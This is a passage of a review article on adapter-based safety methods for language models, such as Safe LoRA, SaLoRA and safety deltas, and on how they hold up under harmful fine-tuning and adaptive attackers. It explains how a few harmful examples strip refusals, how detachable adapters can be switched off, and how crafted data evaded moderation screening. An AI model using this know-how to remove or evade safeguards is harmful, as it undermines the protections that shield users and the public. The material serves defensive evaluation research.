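# How well adapter-based safety methods withstand adaptive attackers and further fine-tuning

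## Adapters, safety methods and what a robustness test must specify

Adapter-based safety methods keep a large language model refusing harmful requests by making a small change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some add the change as a separate component, while others correct someone else's change or merge a ready-made one into the model. They take far less compute than retraining the whole model, and the researchers who propose them usually report that the model refuses harmful requests again and stays useful. Whether the refusals withstand further training or an attacker who knows the method is harder to establish, and depends heavily on what the attacker can do.

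### Fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each example usually pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Developers can teach refusal by pairing harmful requests with refusals. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the training signal. A company that buys or downloads the finished model may then fine-tune it again, for example to answer medical questions or handle customer service.

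That last round can undo the refusal training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers called the share of answers with the top score the harmfulness rate. After training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. More awkwardly for ordinary businesses, one pass over Alpaca, a popular dataset of harmless instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting figures differ because the runs used different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.)

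Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used a low-rank adapter to remove nearly all refusals from a much larger model, with one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of the 783 harmful questions in their benchmark, and the altered model refused 5. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the attack caused no measurable loss of ability. Many defenders now use low-rank adapters to restore refusals.

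### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W₀ and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), froze W₀ and trained only an addition to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices:

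W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it limits the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the layer's output. The constant α scales that change, and dividing α by r saves the developer from retuning the training each time the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero at first and the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

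A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the layer's roughly 16.8 million. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An operator can keep the adapter as a separate file and apply it while the model runs, or can merge it into the weights by computing W once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as it did without the adapter. Anyone who has the adapter can reverse the merge by subtracting (α/r)BA, which gives back W₀. Hu and colleagues presented this as a convenient way to switch between tasks, but if the adapter is what makes the model refuse, the same subtraction removes that refusal behavior.

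### Three families of method

A safety adapter is an adapter trained to make a model refuse harmful requests or follow a safety policy. The reasons for keeping safety in separate parameters are mostly about engineering. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) point out that ordinary safety training mixes refusal with everything else the model does, so fixing a newly found weakness means retraining and redeploying the whole model. Instead of a LoRA pair, they used a small side network that takes the main model's internal state as input and adjusts the model's choice of next token. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) made safety more customizable by using a second network to generate a LoRA adapter for whichever set of policies the operator selects.

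Projection defenses modify an existing update, typically one produced by a customer's fine-tuning. They split the update into a part that lies within a set of directions judged safe and a remainder at right angles to them, and keep only the first part. *Safe LoRA* (2024), the main example, finds the safe directions by comparing the weights of an aligned model with those of an unaligned counterpart. It requires no further training.

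The approach assumes that refusal occupies a few directions which the model's other skills hardly use. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Removing a single refusal-related direction from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, raised the share of harmful prompts it complied with from 0.20 to 0.64, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. This shows that refusal is easy to remove with little loss of mathematical accuracy, but not whether protecting the same direction is enough to preserve refusal. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing repairs, describes this low-rank account as contested and cites work in which safety and capability updates did not separate cleanly.

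The third family works by subtraction and addition. Take a safer and a less safe version of the same model, subtract the weights of the second from those of the first, and the difference is a safety delta. The repair adds some multiple λ of it to a model that has lost its refusals:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + λ(θ_safer − θ_less safe)

Here θ stands for all the weights at once. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed an early version in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. Later methods differ in where they get the two models. *LSSF* (2026) obtains the less safe one by harmful fine-tuning, on the reasoning that making a model unsafe takes much less data than aligning one. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts the delta from a stand-in model of the same architecture and merges it into various downstream models. A closely related method, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned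 LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), transfers only the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one.

A method's requirements often determine who can use it. Seth and colleagues note that repairing a model by weight arithmetic takes seconds but requires reference models, whereas only someone who still has the training data and controls the training run can use a method that changes the fine-tuning itself.

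### Four situations a test may represent

"Robust to harmful fine-tuning" can refer to very different kinds of attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by whether they can only insert samples into the training data, edit the weights, publish adapters for others to download, or upload data to a fine-tuning service. It separately considers what attackers know about the victim's task, the training configuration and the defense. For adapter-based methods, the order in which attacker and defender act is just as important, because a repair does little good if the attacker can act after it.

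| Situation | What the outside party controls | What they know of the defense | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer whose data is accidentally part harmful | The training data, with no wish to attack | Nothing they would use | The provider, if it repairs the model after training |
| Fine-tuning customer who attacks | The training data and perhaps a setting or two | Possibly the published method, seldom its exact settings | The provider, if it repairs the model after training |
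| Holder of the open weights | The weights, the training and the software that runs them | Everything published, plus whatever the weights reveal | The attacker |
| Supplier of third-party adapters | The adapter file | Often the base model and the usual ways of merging | The operator, who may know little about the file |

When a customer weakens a model's safety by accident, nobody is responding to the defense, so a fixed mixture of harmless and harmful data is a fair test. A good result on that test does not show that the defense would stop a malicious customer, who sends the same kind of file through the same interface but chooses its contents carefully. Qi and colleagues, knowing that the provider screened training data, wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content. The moderation tools they tried flagged none of them, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness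 rate from 0% to 87.3%. Screening the data after the upload did not help because the customer could predict what it would flag, and a projection with published settings is predictable in the same way.

Who changes the weights last can also vary within a single situation. The customer's training comes last if the provider installs its safety adapter before training on the customer's data, but the provider's change comes last if it applies the adapter or the projection afterwards. Two papers can therefore use the term "a fine-tuning attack" for tests that run in opposite orders.

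*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can neither restrict who has access to it nor police its inputs and outputs. Further training is only one of the things someone with the weights can do, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that tests of open-weight safeguards should cover a wider range of attacks than harmful fine-tuning.

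The adapter supplier acts first, then waits for an operator to download the file and load or merge it alongside others. The operator may test the file before using it, but a clean result for the file alone is limited evidence of safety, since *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that components that look safe separately can produce an unsafe model once merged.

### Detachability

A safety adapter stored as a separate file protects a model only while it is loaded. Anyone running the weights can leave it out, which takes no skill or training data.

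Several designs include an explicit way to switch off some or all of the adapter's effect. In *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that read both images and text, a gate g scales the adapter's contribution, so the layer computes W + g(α/r)BA. A detector sets g to 1 when the answer seems to be becoming risky and to 0 otherwise. At 0 the model behaves exactly as the frozen original does, which is meant to leave harmless conversations unaffected. Krishna and colleagues provide a setting that adjusts the balance between the base model's preferences and the adapter's, and at one extreme it uses only the base model's preferences. Pathmanathan and Huang let the operator mask individual policies, and masking a policy generally made the model less safe in the matching category. The exceptions were categories such as physical violence, where the underlying model had already learned to refuse.

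None of this is a weakness when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the customer only sends and receives text and has no access to g or to the dial. In a downloaded model, the user has that control. An attacker would switch the adapter off, leaving only whatever safety the base model already had, so an attack success rate measured with the adapter on describes a configuration the attacker would not choose to run.

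Merging a safety delta into the weights and publishing only the merged model makes the delta somewhat harder to avoid, because there is no separate file to leave out. But a user who also has the earlier version can go back to it, and many base models are public. A projection defense leaves nothing to detach, but anyone fine-tuning the model themselves can skip the projection step. Work such as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) attempts the harder task of building protection into the released weights so that it withstands deliberate modification.

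### The attacker who knows the defense

The standard for judging such claims comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers fool by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Around 2018, many published defenses looked strong because the usual attacks failed against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses presented at one leading conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal attackers use to decide how to adjust a picture, without making the classifier much harder to fool. The paper's attacks, designed to get around this obstacle, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

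They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the stated threat model (the account of what the attacker knows and may do). They observe that the defender has the heavier burden, because one successful attack refutes a defense and the defender has to show that none can succeed.

Researchers accepted the rule but often failed to follow it well. By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, most of which had such tests. The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found similarly weak testing in language-model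 research. Their adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

The rule needs some adjustment for adapters. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, which seems right for attacks through the prompt. But an attacker with open weights and an unlimited budget could retrain the model from scratch, and no safeguard in the weights would survive that. A test of an open-weight model is therefore informative only if it states how much the attacker spent. The $200 figure from Lermen and colleagues is a useful reference point for how low that cost has been.

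### What the tests count

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model gives the response the attacker wants. A static test measures it on the defended model as it stands, or against one fixed attack chosen without regard to the defense. A more determined attack can produce a much higher rate, and the increase can be hard to predict. On 50 harmful requests, Ma and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 24% when asked plainly and 48% after an automated search for prompts that got past its refusals. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 20% and 22%. They call the second measurement adaptive because the search responds to the model being attacked. An adaptive attacker in the stricter sense of Athalye and colleagues would also redesign the search around a particular defense, so a search like Ma and colleagues' may underestimate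 the attack success rate on a defended model.

A robustness test must specify who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues used two automated judges, and Llama Guard alone gave attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher than a count that required both judges to agree.

Refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model explicitly declines. Researchers often count refusals by searching for stock phrases. Lermen and colleagues searched for wording such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and *CSULoRA* (2026), a method for finding a safe version of a LoRA update, uses a long list of patterns. This is easy to do, but the refusal rate is not one minus the unsafe rate, because a model may apologise and then answer anyway, or produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 of their altered model's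 answers on their own benchmark and added the refusals that the phrase search had missed.

Ma and colleagues warn that a model that has lost its abilities in a merge may refuse everything and so score well on safety. They therefore report a capability score beside each safety score. Seth and colleagues also don't treat a high refusal rate as proof of safety, and they separately report over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refuses.

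Utility is how well the model still does the task it was fine-tuned for, along with general tasks. In *Safe LoRA*'s test on summarising dialogues, fine-tuning raised Llama-2's word overlap with reference summaries from about 34% to about 50%. A defense that restores refusal by erasing that 16-point gain has in effect undone the fine-tuning.

This last possibility calls for a matched control, which changes the weights by the same amount as the defense but without its supposed safety information. Suppose a projection removes a third of a harmful update and the refusals come back. Removing any other third might have had the same effect, because a smaller update does less damage. The control therefore removes an equally large part in random directions. If refusal recovers just as well, the recovery did not depend on which directions were judged safe.

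## What the authors of each method tested

Most papers that propose an adapter-based safety method test it in much the same way and with the same datasets. The researchers take a chat model that refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it until it complies with more of them, then apply the method and count again how many harmful requests it complies with. The harmless instructions come from Alpaca, and the attack uses PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The models are small, mostly between 1 and 13 billion parameters.

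### Projecting the update: Safe LoRA

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues proposed *Safe LoRA* in 2024, and many later methods modify it or compare themselves with it. For each layer that a customer's adapter changes, they subtract the weights of the base model, which has only learned to predict text, from those of the chat model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V holds everything that turned the base model into a chat assistant, so it contains conversational skills as well as refusals. The method treats the directions spanned by V's columns as safe. To keep only the part of an update that lies in those directions, it multiplies the update by the projector

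Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

It then computes the cosine similarity between the original update ΔW and the projected update ĈΔW. This is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the projected update replaces the original; otherwise the layer keeps the customer's update.

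For example, in two dimensions, suppose the only safe direction is (1,0) and fine-tuning produced the update (3,4). Projection turns the update into (3,0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 therefore leaves the update unchanged, while a threshold of 0.7 replaces it with (3,0). The replacement is also shorter, with length 3 instead of 5, and Hsu and colleagues did not include a matched control to check whether the smaller change alone explains the benefit.

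If a real weight matrix V is square and has full rank, its columns span every direction, so Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The paper's main results use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Computing C takes 0.0086 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for Ĉ. C stretches or shrinks each direction by an amount that depends on how strongly V points that way and on how large V is overall, so it is not strictly a projector. After training on harmful examples alone, the mean harmfulness score on GPT-4's scale from 1 to 5 was 1.055 with C and 1.18 with Ĉ.

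The harshest test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad alone. This raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 95.76%, and projecting every layer brought it back to 3.03%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, was 6.31 for the original model, 4.54 after the attack and 6.34 after the repair. The repaired model matched the original on every measure, but because PureBad teaches nothing useful, erasing nearly all of the fine-tuning would give the same result as removing only its harmful effects.

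The dialogue-summary test is more informative because the fine-tuning also teaches a useful skill that the defense should preserve. Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 harmless dialogues and projected 7 of the 64 adapted layers. The attack success rate fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summaries' word overlap with the references fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. Fine-tuning on the dialogues alone had produced an attack success rate of 9.70%, so projection left the model about as safe as one fine-tuned without the harmful examples.

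The method worked less well on other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and its rate fell from 20.61% to 10.30%. A simpler defense, mixing safety examples into the training data, lowered it to 8.48%. On Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, and word overlap dropped by about 3.5 points.

*Safe LoRA* tested fine-tuning files in which 10%, 30% and 50% of the examples were harmful. As that share rose, the undefended model's attack success rate climbed to 80.91%, while with the defense it stayed between 8.79% and 12%. But *Safe LoRA* also raised the number of projected layers, from 7 to 18 to 34, to match the known share of harmful data in each file. A real provider wouldn't know that share and would have to infer it from the update itself. The paper offers one possible signal, a measure of how closely the projected weights resemble the originals,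 which was 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for the dialogue mixture and 0.45 for PureBad.

Results also vary a good deal from run to run, so differences of one or two points between methods mean little. After the dialogue mixture, the undefended Llama-2 model had a rate of 45.45% in the main results but 18.18% at a 10% harmful share in the series that varied that share, although the paper describes the two settings as the same.

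Both figures come from a search for refusal phrases, and the list includes "illegal" and "Hello!" as well as "I cannot". An answer that complies but mentions that the activity is illegal would count as a refusal. Hsu and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting harmfulness scores assigned by GPT-4.

They also acknowledge that because their method is public, future attackers may find a way around it. They did not look for one themselves, but other researchers have since done so.

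### Pruning and soft shrinkage

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, or SPLoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the matrix V and the exact projector but uses the projection to choose which layers lose their adapters. It scores each layer by taking the distance between the layer's update and its projection, subtracting the average distance across layers, and dividing by a measure of the spread. It then deletes the adapter from the ten layers with the highest scores, which returns those layers to the chat model's own weights. In the two-dimensional example, the distance is 4, and (3,4) becomes (0,0) if the layer is among the ten.

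The adjusted score ranks layers in the same order as plain distance, because it subtracts the same average from every layer's distance and divides by the same spread. Plain distance grows with the size of the update. For example, doubling an update from (3,4) to (6,8) doubles its distance from the horizontal axis from 4 to 8 but leaves its cosine similarity with that axis at 0.6. SPLoRA is therefore more likely than *Safe LoRA* to select a layer simply because fine-tuning changed it a lot.

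Ao and colleagues tested SPLoRA on three Llama models and Gemma-7B, using a mixture of 1,000 dialogues and the 100 PureBad examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 5.22% originally, 25.32% after ordinary LoRA training and 6.92% after pruning, while the word-overlap score barely changed (31.04 to 30.86). On Gemma, pruning lowered the attack success rate from 70.46% to 25.64%. With Alpaca in place of the dialogues, it lowered Llama-2's rate from 80.81% to 7.18%. SPLoRA usually had a lower rate than the other methods, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct an earlier defense called Vaccine did slightly better (7.42% against 8.85%).

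One comparison by Ao and colleagues bears directly on whether the safe directions matter. In a variant of their method, they selected the same ten layers but replaced each update with its projection onto the safe directions instead of deleting it. On Llama-2 with the dialogue mixture, the attack success rate was 6.73% with replacement and 6.92% with deletion, and the word-overlap scores were 31.12 and 30.86. Keeping the supposedly safe part of the update in those layers therefore made almost no difference. The choice of layers may still have mattered, but Ao and colleagues would have needed to prune ten layers at random to show that.

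They chose ten after trying 5, 10, 15 and 20 on Llama-2 and the dialogue mixture, the same model and data as in their main results. The rates were 7.93%, 6.92%, 7.56% and 8.62%, respectively. If deleting updates only undid harm, deleting more of them should not have made the model less safe, so either the layers interact or the differences are noise.

*CSULoRA* (2026) avoids the all-or-nothing decision. It looks at both sides of a weight matrix, the inputs it responds to and the outputs it produces, and on each side keeps the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). Dropping the weak directions also avoids the problem of a projector that spans everything. Each update then splits into four parts: one inside the safe directions on both sides, two inside on one side only, and one outside on both. The method keeps the part inside on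 both sides exactly and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

Here E is the energy of a given part of the update, and E_ref is the energy of the fully safe part plus 5% of the energy of the whole update. A part with much less energy than the safe part barely changes, while a part with most of the update's energy shrinks sharply.

In a one-sided version of the example, the safe component of (3, 4) has energy 9, the other component has 16 and the whole has 25. E_ref is 9 + 0.05 × 25 = 10.25, and γ is about 0.39. The 4 shrinks to about 1.56, so the corrected update is (3, 1.56), compared with (3, 0) under projection and (0, 0) under pruning. If an update has no safe part, the formula still keeps about 5% of it. A final step compresses the corrected update back to the adapter's original rank so it fits in an ordinary LoRA file.

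The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. They measured utility with IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about format and content. In their earlier tests, fine-tuned and untouched models had performed almost the same on general response-generation and summarisation tasks, which is a reason for some caution about utility figures elsewhere.

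Fine-tuning raised Llama's attack success rate from 2.69% to 60.58%, and the correction lowered it to 1.73%. Fine-tuning also raised its IFEval score from 73.57% to 82.96%, but the correction lowered it to 79.20%, removing about 40% of the gain. Gemma did better, with a final attack success rate of 1.35% and an IFEval score slightly above that of the uncorrected model. In the same experiment, *Safe LoRA* worked on Gemma but not on Llama.

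The final rates are only slightly lower than the original models' rates. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1.73% is 9 successes and 2.69% is 14. The paper also notes that matching refusal patterns does not show whether an answer was actually harmful, and that the difference between a chat model and its base model is only a proxy for safety.

### Constraining the training: SaLoRA

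*Safe LoRA*, *SPLoRA* and *CSULoRA* all repair an adapter after training. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the training itself. They first trained a simple classifier for each layer of the original Llama-2 model, using the model's internal activity to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe answers. When they applied the same classifiers after LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy dropped by more than 10% in each layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had altered the internal signals that trigger refusal.

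Their remedy starts from about 300 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They run these through the model and collect what each layer produces, then find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs. If U is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the safety module is

C = I − UUᵀ

and the layer adds CBA to its weights instead of BA. (They subtract the adapter's starting value from the frozen weights, so that the model initially behaves like the original.) Because C removes anything along the 32 directions, the adapter cannot write to them, however the customer trains A and B.

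*Safe LoRA* keeps the part of an update that lies inside the directions it has identified, whereas *SaLoRA* keeps the part outside them. If (1,0) were a protected direction, *SaLoRA* would turn an update of (3,4) into (0,4). The two methods do not contradict each other, because *Safe LoRA* derives its directions from a difference between weights and *SaLoRA* derives them from the model's responses to harmful prompts. But "safe direction" does mean different things in different papers.

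The restriction makes training harder. With the usual LoRA starting values, *SaLoRA* learned commonsense reasoning less well than plain LoRA, so the researchers compute starting values from a sample of the customer's data. With these values, *SaLoRA* averaged 62.9% accuracy on eight commonsense tests, compared with 59.2% for plain LoRA at the same rank.

For its main safety test, *SaLoRA* fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, with no harmful examples, and used the classifier Llama Guard to label their answers to harmful prompts. At rank 16, Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 23.7% with plain LoRA and to 3.5% with SaLoRA. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with plain LoRA and to 2.9% with SaLoRA. Mistral-7B was already unsafe, at 47.8%. Its share rose to 82.5% with plain LoRA but fell to 31.7% with SaLoRA, which the researchers tentatively attribute to fine-tuning weakening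 the model's other features. The test prompts and the prompts used to build the safety module both came from AdvBench. They do not overlap but are similar in style, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

The paper also tests a prompt attack. The researchers added a string of text to harmful requests and gave them to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. An automated search had found that this string broke refusals in two other models, Vicuna and Llama-2. With *SaLoRA*, the rate of harmful responses stayed close to the original model's. This is a static test, because nobody searched for a string that would work against *SaLoRA* itself.

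After training, Li, Si and colleagues multiply C into B and save an adapter about twice the usual size. C then no longer constrains anything, so a later customer could train an ordinary adapter on top without it. The researchers do not test how that would affect refusals.

### Merged safety deltas

Projection and pruning remove part of the customer's update, while a safety delta adds to the update without removing anything. Adding a delta of (2,0) to the example update (3,4) gives (5,4), which leaves the questionable second component unchanged. The method relies on the added part outweighing the harm.

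RESTA, the 2024 method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, adds one such delta to the whole model. They combined it with DARE, which drops a random share of the changes made by fine-tuning and scales up the rest to compensate. They reasoned that many of those changes are redundant. They tested Llama-2 models fine-tuned for several kinds of task and measured the share of unsafe answers on CATQA, a set of harmful questions. For models given adapter-style fine-tuning, the average share across tasks fell from 33.57% to 12.17%. For fully fine-tuned models, it fell from 22.16% to 4.34%. The adapter case is more relevant here, and about a third of the unsafe answers remained in it.

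*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares each fine-tuned layer with a safety-aligned subspace, much as *Safe LoRA* does. It then merges the layers that deviate from that subspace with the corresponding layers of a safety-aligned model, and leaves the customer's other layers unchanged. This should protect utility better than adding a delta to every layer, provided the comparison identifies the right layers.

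Djuhera and colleagues also show how much a comparison with *Safe LoRA* depends on its threshold, τ. They tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 on Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5. For Qwen-2, they built the safe subspace twice, once using the base model and once using a model trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were the same, and the remaining difference seemed to amount to a change in the scale of τ.

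Other researchers tuned *Safe LoRA* less when they compared it with their own methods. Li, Si and colleagues set its threshold τ to 0.35, the value from *Safe LoRA*'s own dialogue test, for all four of their models. *CSULoRA* found that 0.35 projected very few layers in its setting and used the software's default of 0.5. A poor result for *Safe LoRA* in another paper may therefore reflect an unsuitable threshold, though a provider choosing τ without seeing the attack would have the same problem.

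*LoX* (2025), short for low-rank extrapolation, applies the delta before the customer's fine-tuning. Perin, Chen and colleagues take the difference between the aligned model and its base, find its k strongest directions and push the model further along them:

W_LoX = W_aligned + α · Proj_k(W_aligned − W_base)

If alignment originally moved a weight by (2,0) and α is 1, the exaggerated version moves it by (4,0). Later training has to undo this larger change before the refusals disappear. Perin and colleagues report that the method lowered attack success rates by 11 to 54 percentage points across harmless and harmful fine-tuning. Unlike the tests of the repairs, these tests have the customer fine-tune the model after the method is applied.

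### Safety adapters

A provider can load a safety adapter, which supplies the refusals, beneath a customer's adapter, which supplies the new skill. Hsu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement when they compared *Safe LoRA* with Vaccine. They trained one LoRA with Vaccine and then a second on the customer's data. Vaccine trains a model on safe answers while disturbing its internal activity, to help the safe behavior withstand later changes.

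The defense held up badly when fine-tuning added a second adapter. The attack success rate was 94.85% after fine-tuning on the dialogue mixture, compared with 45.45% with no defense, and 87.27% after fine-tuning on PureBad alone, compared with 95.76% with no defense. Continuing to train the same adapter instead gave an attack success rate of 80.30% on the dialogue mixture and ruined the summaries, which had a word overlap of only 10.83%.

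These figures come from researchers with a competing method, and another group's results look very different. Ao and colleagues also ran Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples, and found an attack success rate of 12.96%. Li, Si and colleagues, who fine-tuned only on harmless data, found that Vaccine helped Llama-2-7B slightly and made the 13-billion-parameter version worse. They suspected that their 300 or so safety examples were too few for the larger model. The same defense can appear excellent or useless depending on who sets it up, and the evidence does not settle whether a refusal-trained adapter survives a second one.

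Pathmanathan and Huang designed *Compliance2LoRA* to avoid training a separate model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n policies. It converts each policy's text into a list of numbers, combines the lists for the policies the operator has switched on, and passes the result to a network that outputs the matrices A and B. Every layer of the language model uses the same generated weights, which keeps the generator small.

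To train the generator, they collected a reasoning model's answers with and without the relevant policy in its prompt. The generator learned to produce adapters that imitate the answers given with the policy when the policy is on, and those given without it when the policy is off. They then trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to sharpen the contrast.

The tests used two distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and harmful prompts held out from training. With every policy switched on in the adapter, the share of answers that Llama Guard judged safe rose from 70.8% to 90.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 80.0% to 97.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave 87.5% and 93.6%. On the larger model, the adapter averaged 577 tokens per query, against 2,082 with the policies in the prompt.

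Switching policies off was less precise. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, the larger model's explicit reasoning about them fell by 77% and 52%, and its reasoning about sexual content hardly changed. But with the privacy and sexual-content policies off, its reasoning about misinformation rose by 34% even though that policy was still on, so an operator could not assume that each switch affects only its own policy.

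These experiments measure how well the adapter improves answers to harmful prompts. None of them involves fine-tuning the protected model, so they don't show how well the adapter would work after the kind of training whose damage the other methods are meant to repair.

### Which tests the papers include

The table covers the five papers that correct, constrain or generate an adapter. "No test" means that the researchers did not run the experiment, which is not evidence that the method would have failed.

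| Method | Fine-tuning data used | Attacker who knows the defense | Further fine-tuning after the defense | Quantization | Other adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe LoRA* | Harmless, mixed and harmful only | No test; the paper acknowledges the risk | No test | No test | No test, except of Vaccine as a rival |
| *SaLoRA* | Harmless only | No test; one fixed prompt attack prepared on other models | No test | No test | No test |
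| *Safe Pruning LoRA* | Harmless and mixed | No test | No test | No test; quantization-aware pruning is planned work | No test |
| *CSULoRA* | Mixed | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| *Compliance2LoRA* | None | No test | No test | No test | No test; it combines policies within one adapter |

The main results of all five papers also omit over-refusal. The utility tests might not reveal it, because requests to summarise a dialogue or answer a commonsense question seldom look like harmful ones.

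The experiments are much better suited to accidental damage. Three groups fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca without harmful examples, and each found that its own method removed most of the damage. The attack success rate fell from 86.67% to 6.67% with Safe LoRA and from 25.23% to 4.61% with SPLoRA. The harmful rate was 3.5% with SaLoRA, compared with 23.7% with plain LoRA. The rates without a defense differ too widely to rank the methods, since the groups trained for different lengths of time and did not all count harmful answers the same way. But all three results indicate that a provider who controls the training or acts after it can prevent or repair most of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of performance on the customer's task.

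The case for these repairs is weaker when a customer's file happens to contain some harmful examples. The repairs worked well on the Llama models in their developers' own tests, but on the older Gemma model, after training on the dialogue mixture, 32% of attacks still succeeded with Safe LoRA and 26% with SPLoRA.

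## Experiments with attackers who know the defense

None of the five groups in the table above tested its method against an attacker who had studied it. A few experiments from 2026 come closer, but most use a simplified variant of a published method. The attackers also adapt to different degrees. Some only train whatever the defender has not locked, or train for longer than the defender expected, while others shape the whole weight update so that a particular repair will miss the harmful part.

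### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

If refusal depends on certain layers, a provider that controls the fine-tuning could freeze those layers and let the customer train the rest. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested this defense on six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The attackers trained LoRA adapters on between 5 and 100 harmful questions and answers, with three runs at each size. An answer counted as a refusal only if it was fluent and contained a refusal phrase. Llama Guard separately classified answers as safe or unsafe.

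The researchers first looked for layers worth protecting. They ran the original and compromised models side by side on the same prompt and, at one chosen layer, overwrote the compromised model's internal state with the original's for every new token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, overwriting the state at layer 12 had almost no effect, but doing so at layer 15 restored most of the refusals. The layers above 15 could therefore still produce a refusal when they received an undamaged state, which suggested that the layers up to 15 were the ones to protect.

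Lee and colleagues then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. The attacker knew which layers were frozen and trained the other 14. After training on five harmful examples, the model still refused 91–96% of AdvBench requests, about as many as the original model. Without the freeze, it refused 0–5%. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 100, the model refused at most 1% of requests, and the other five models, each with its own frozen layers, also refused almost none.

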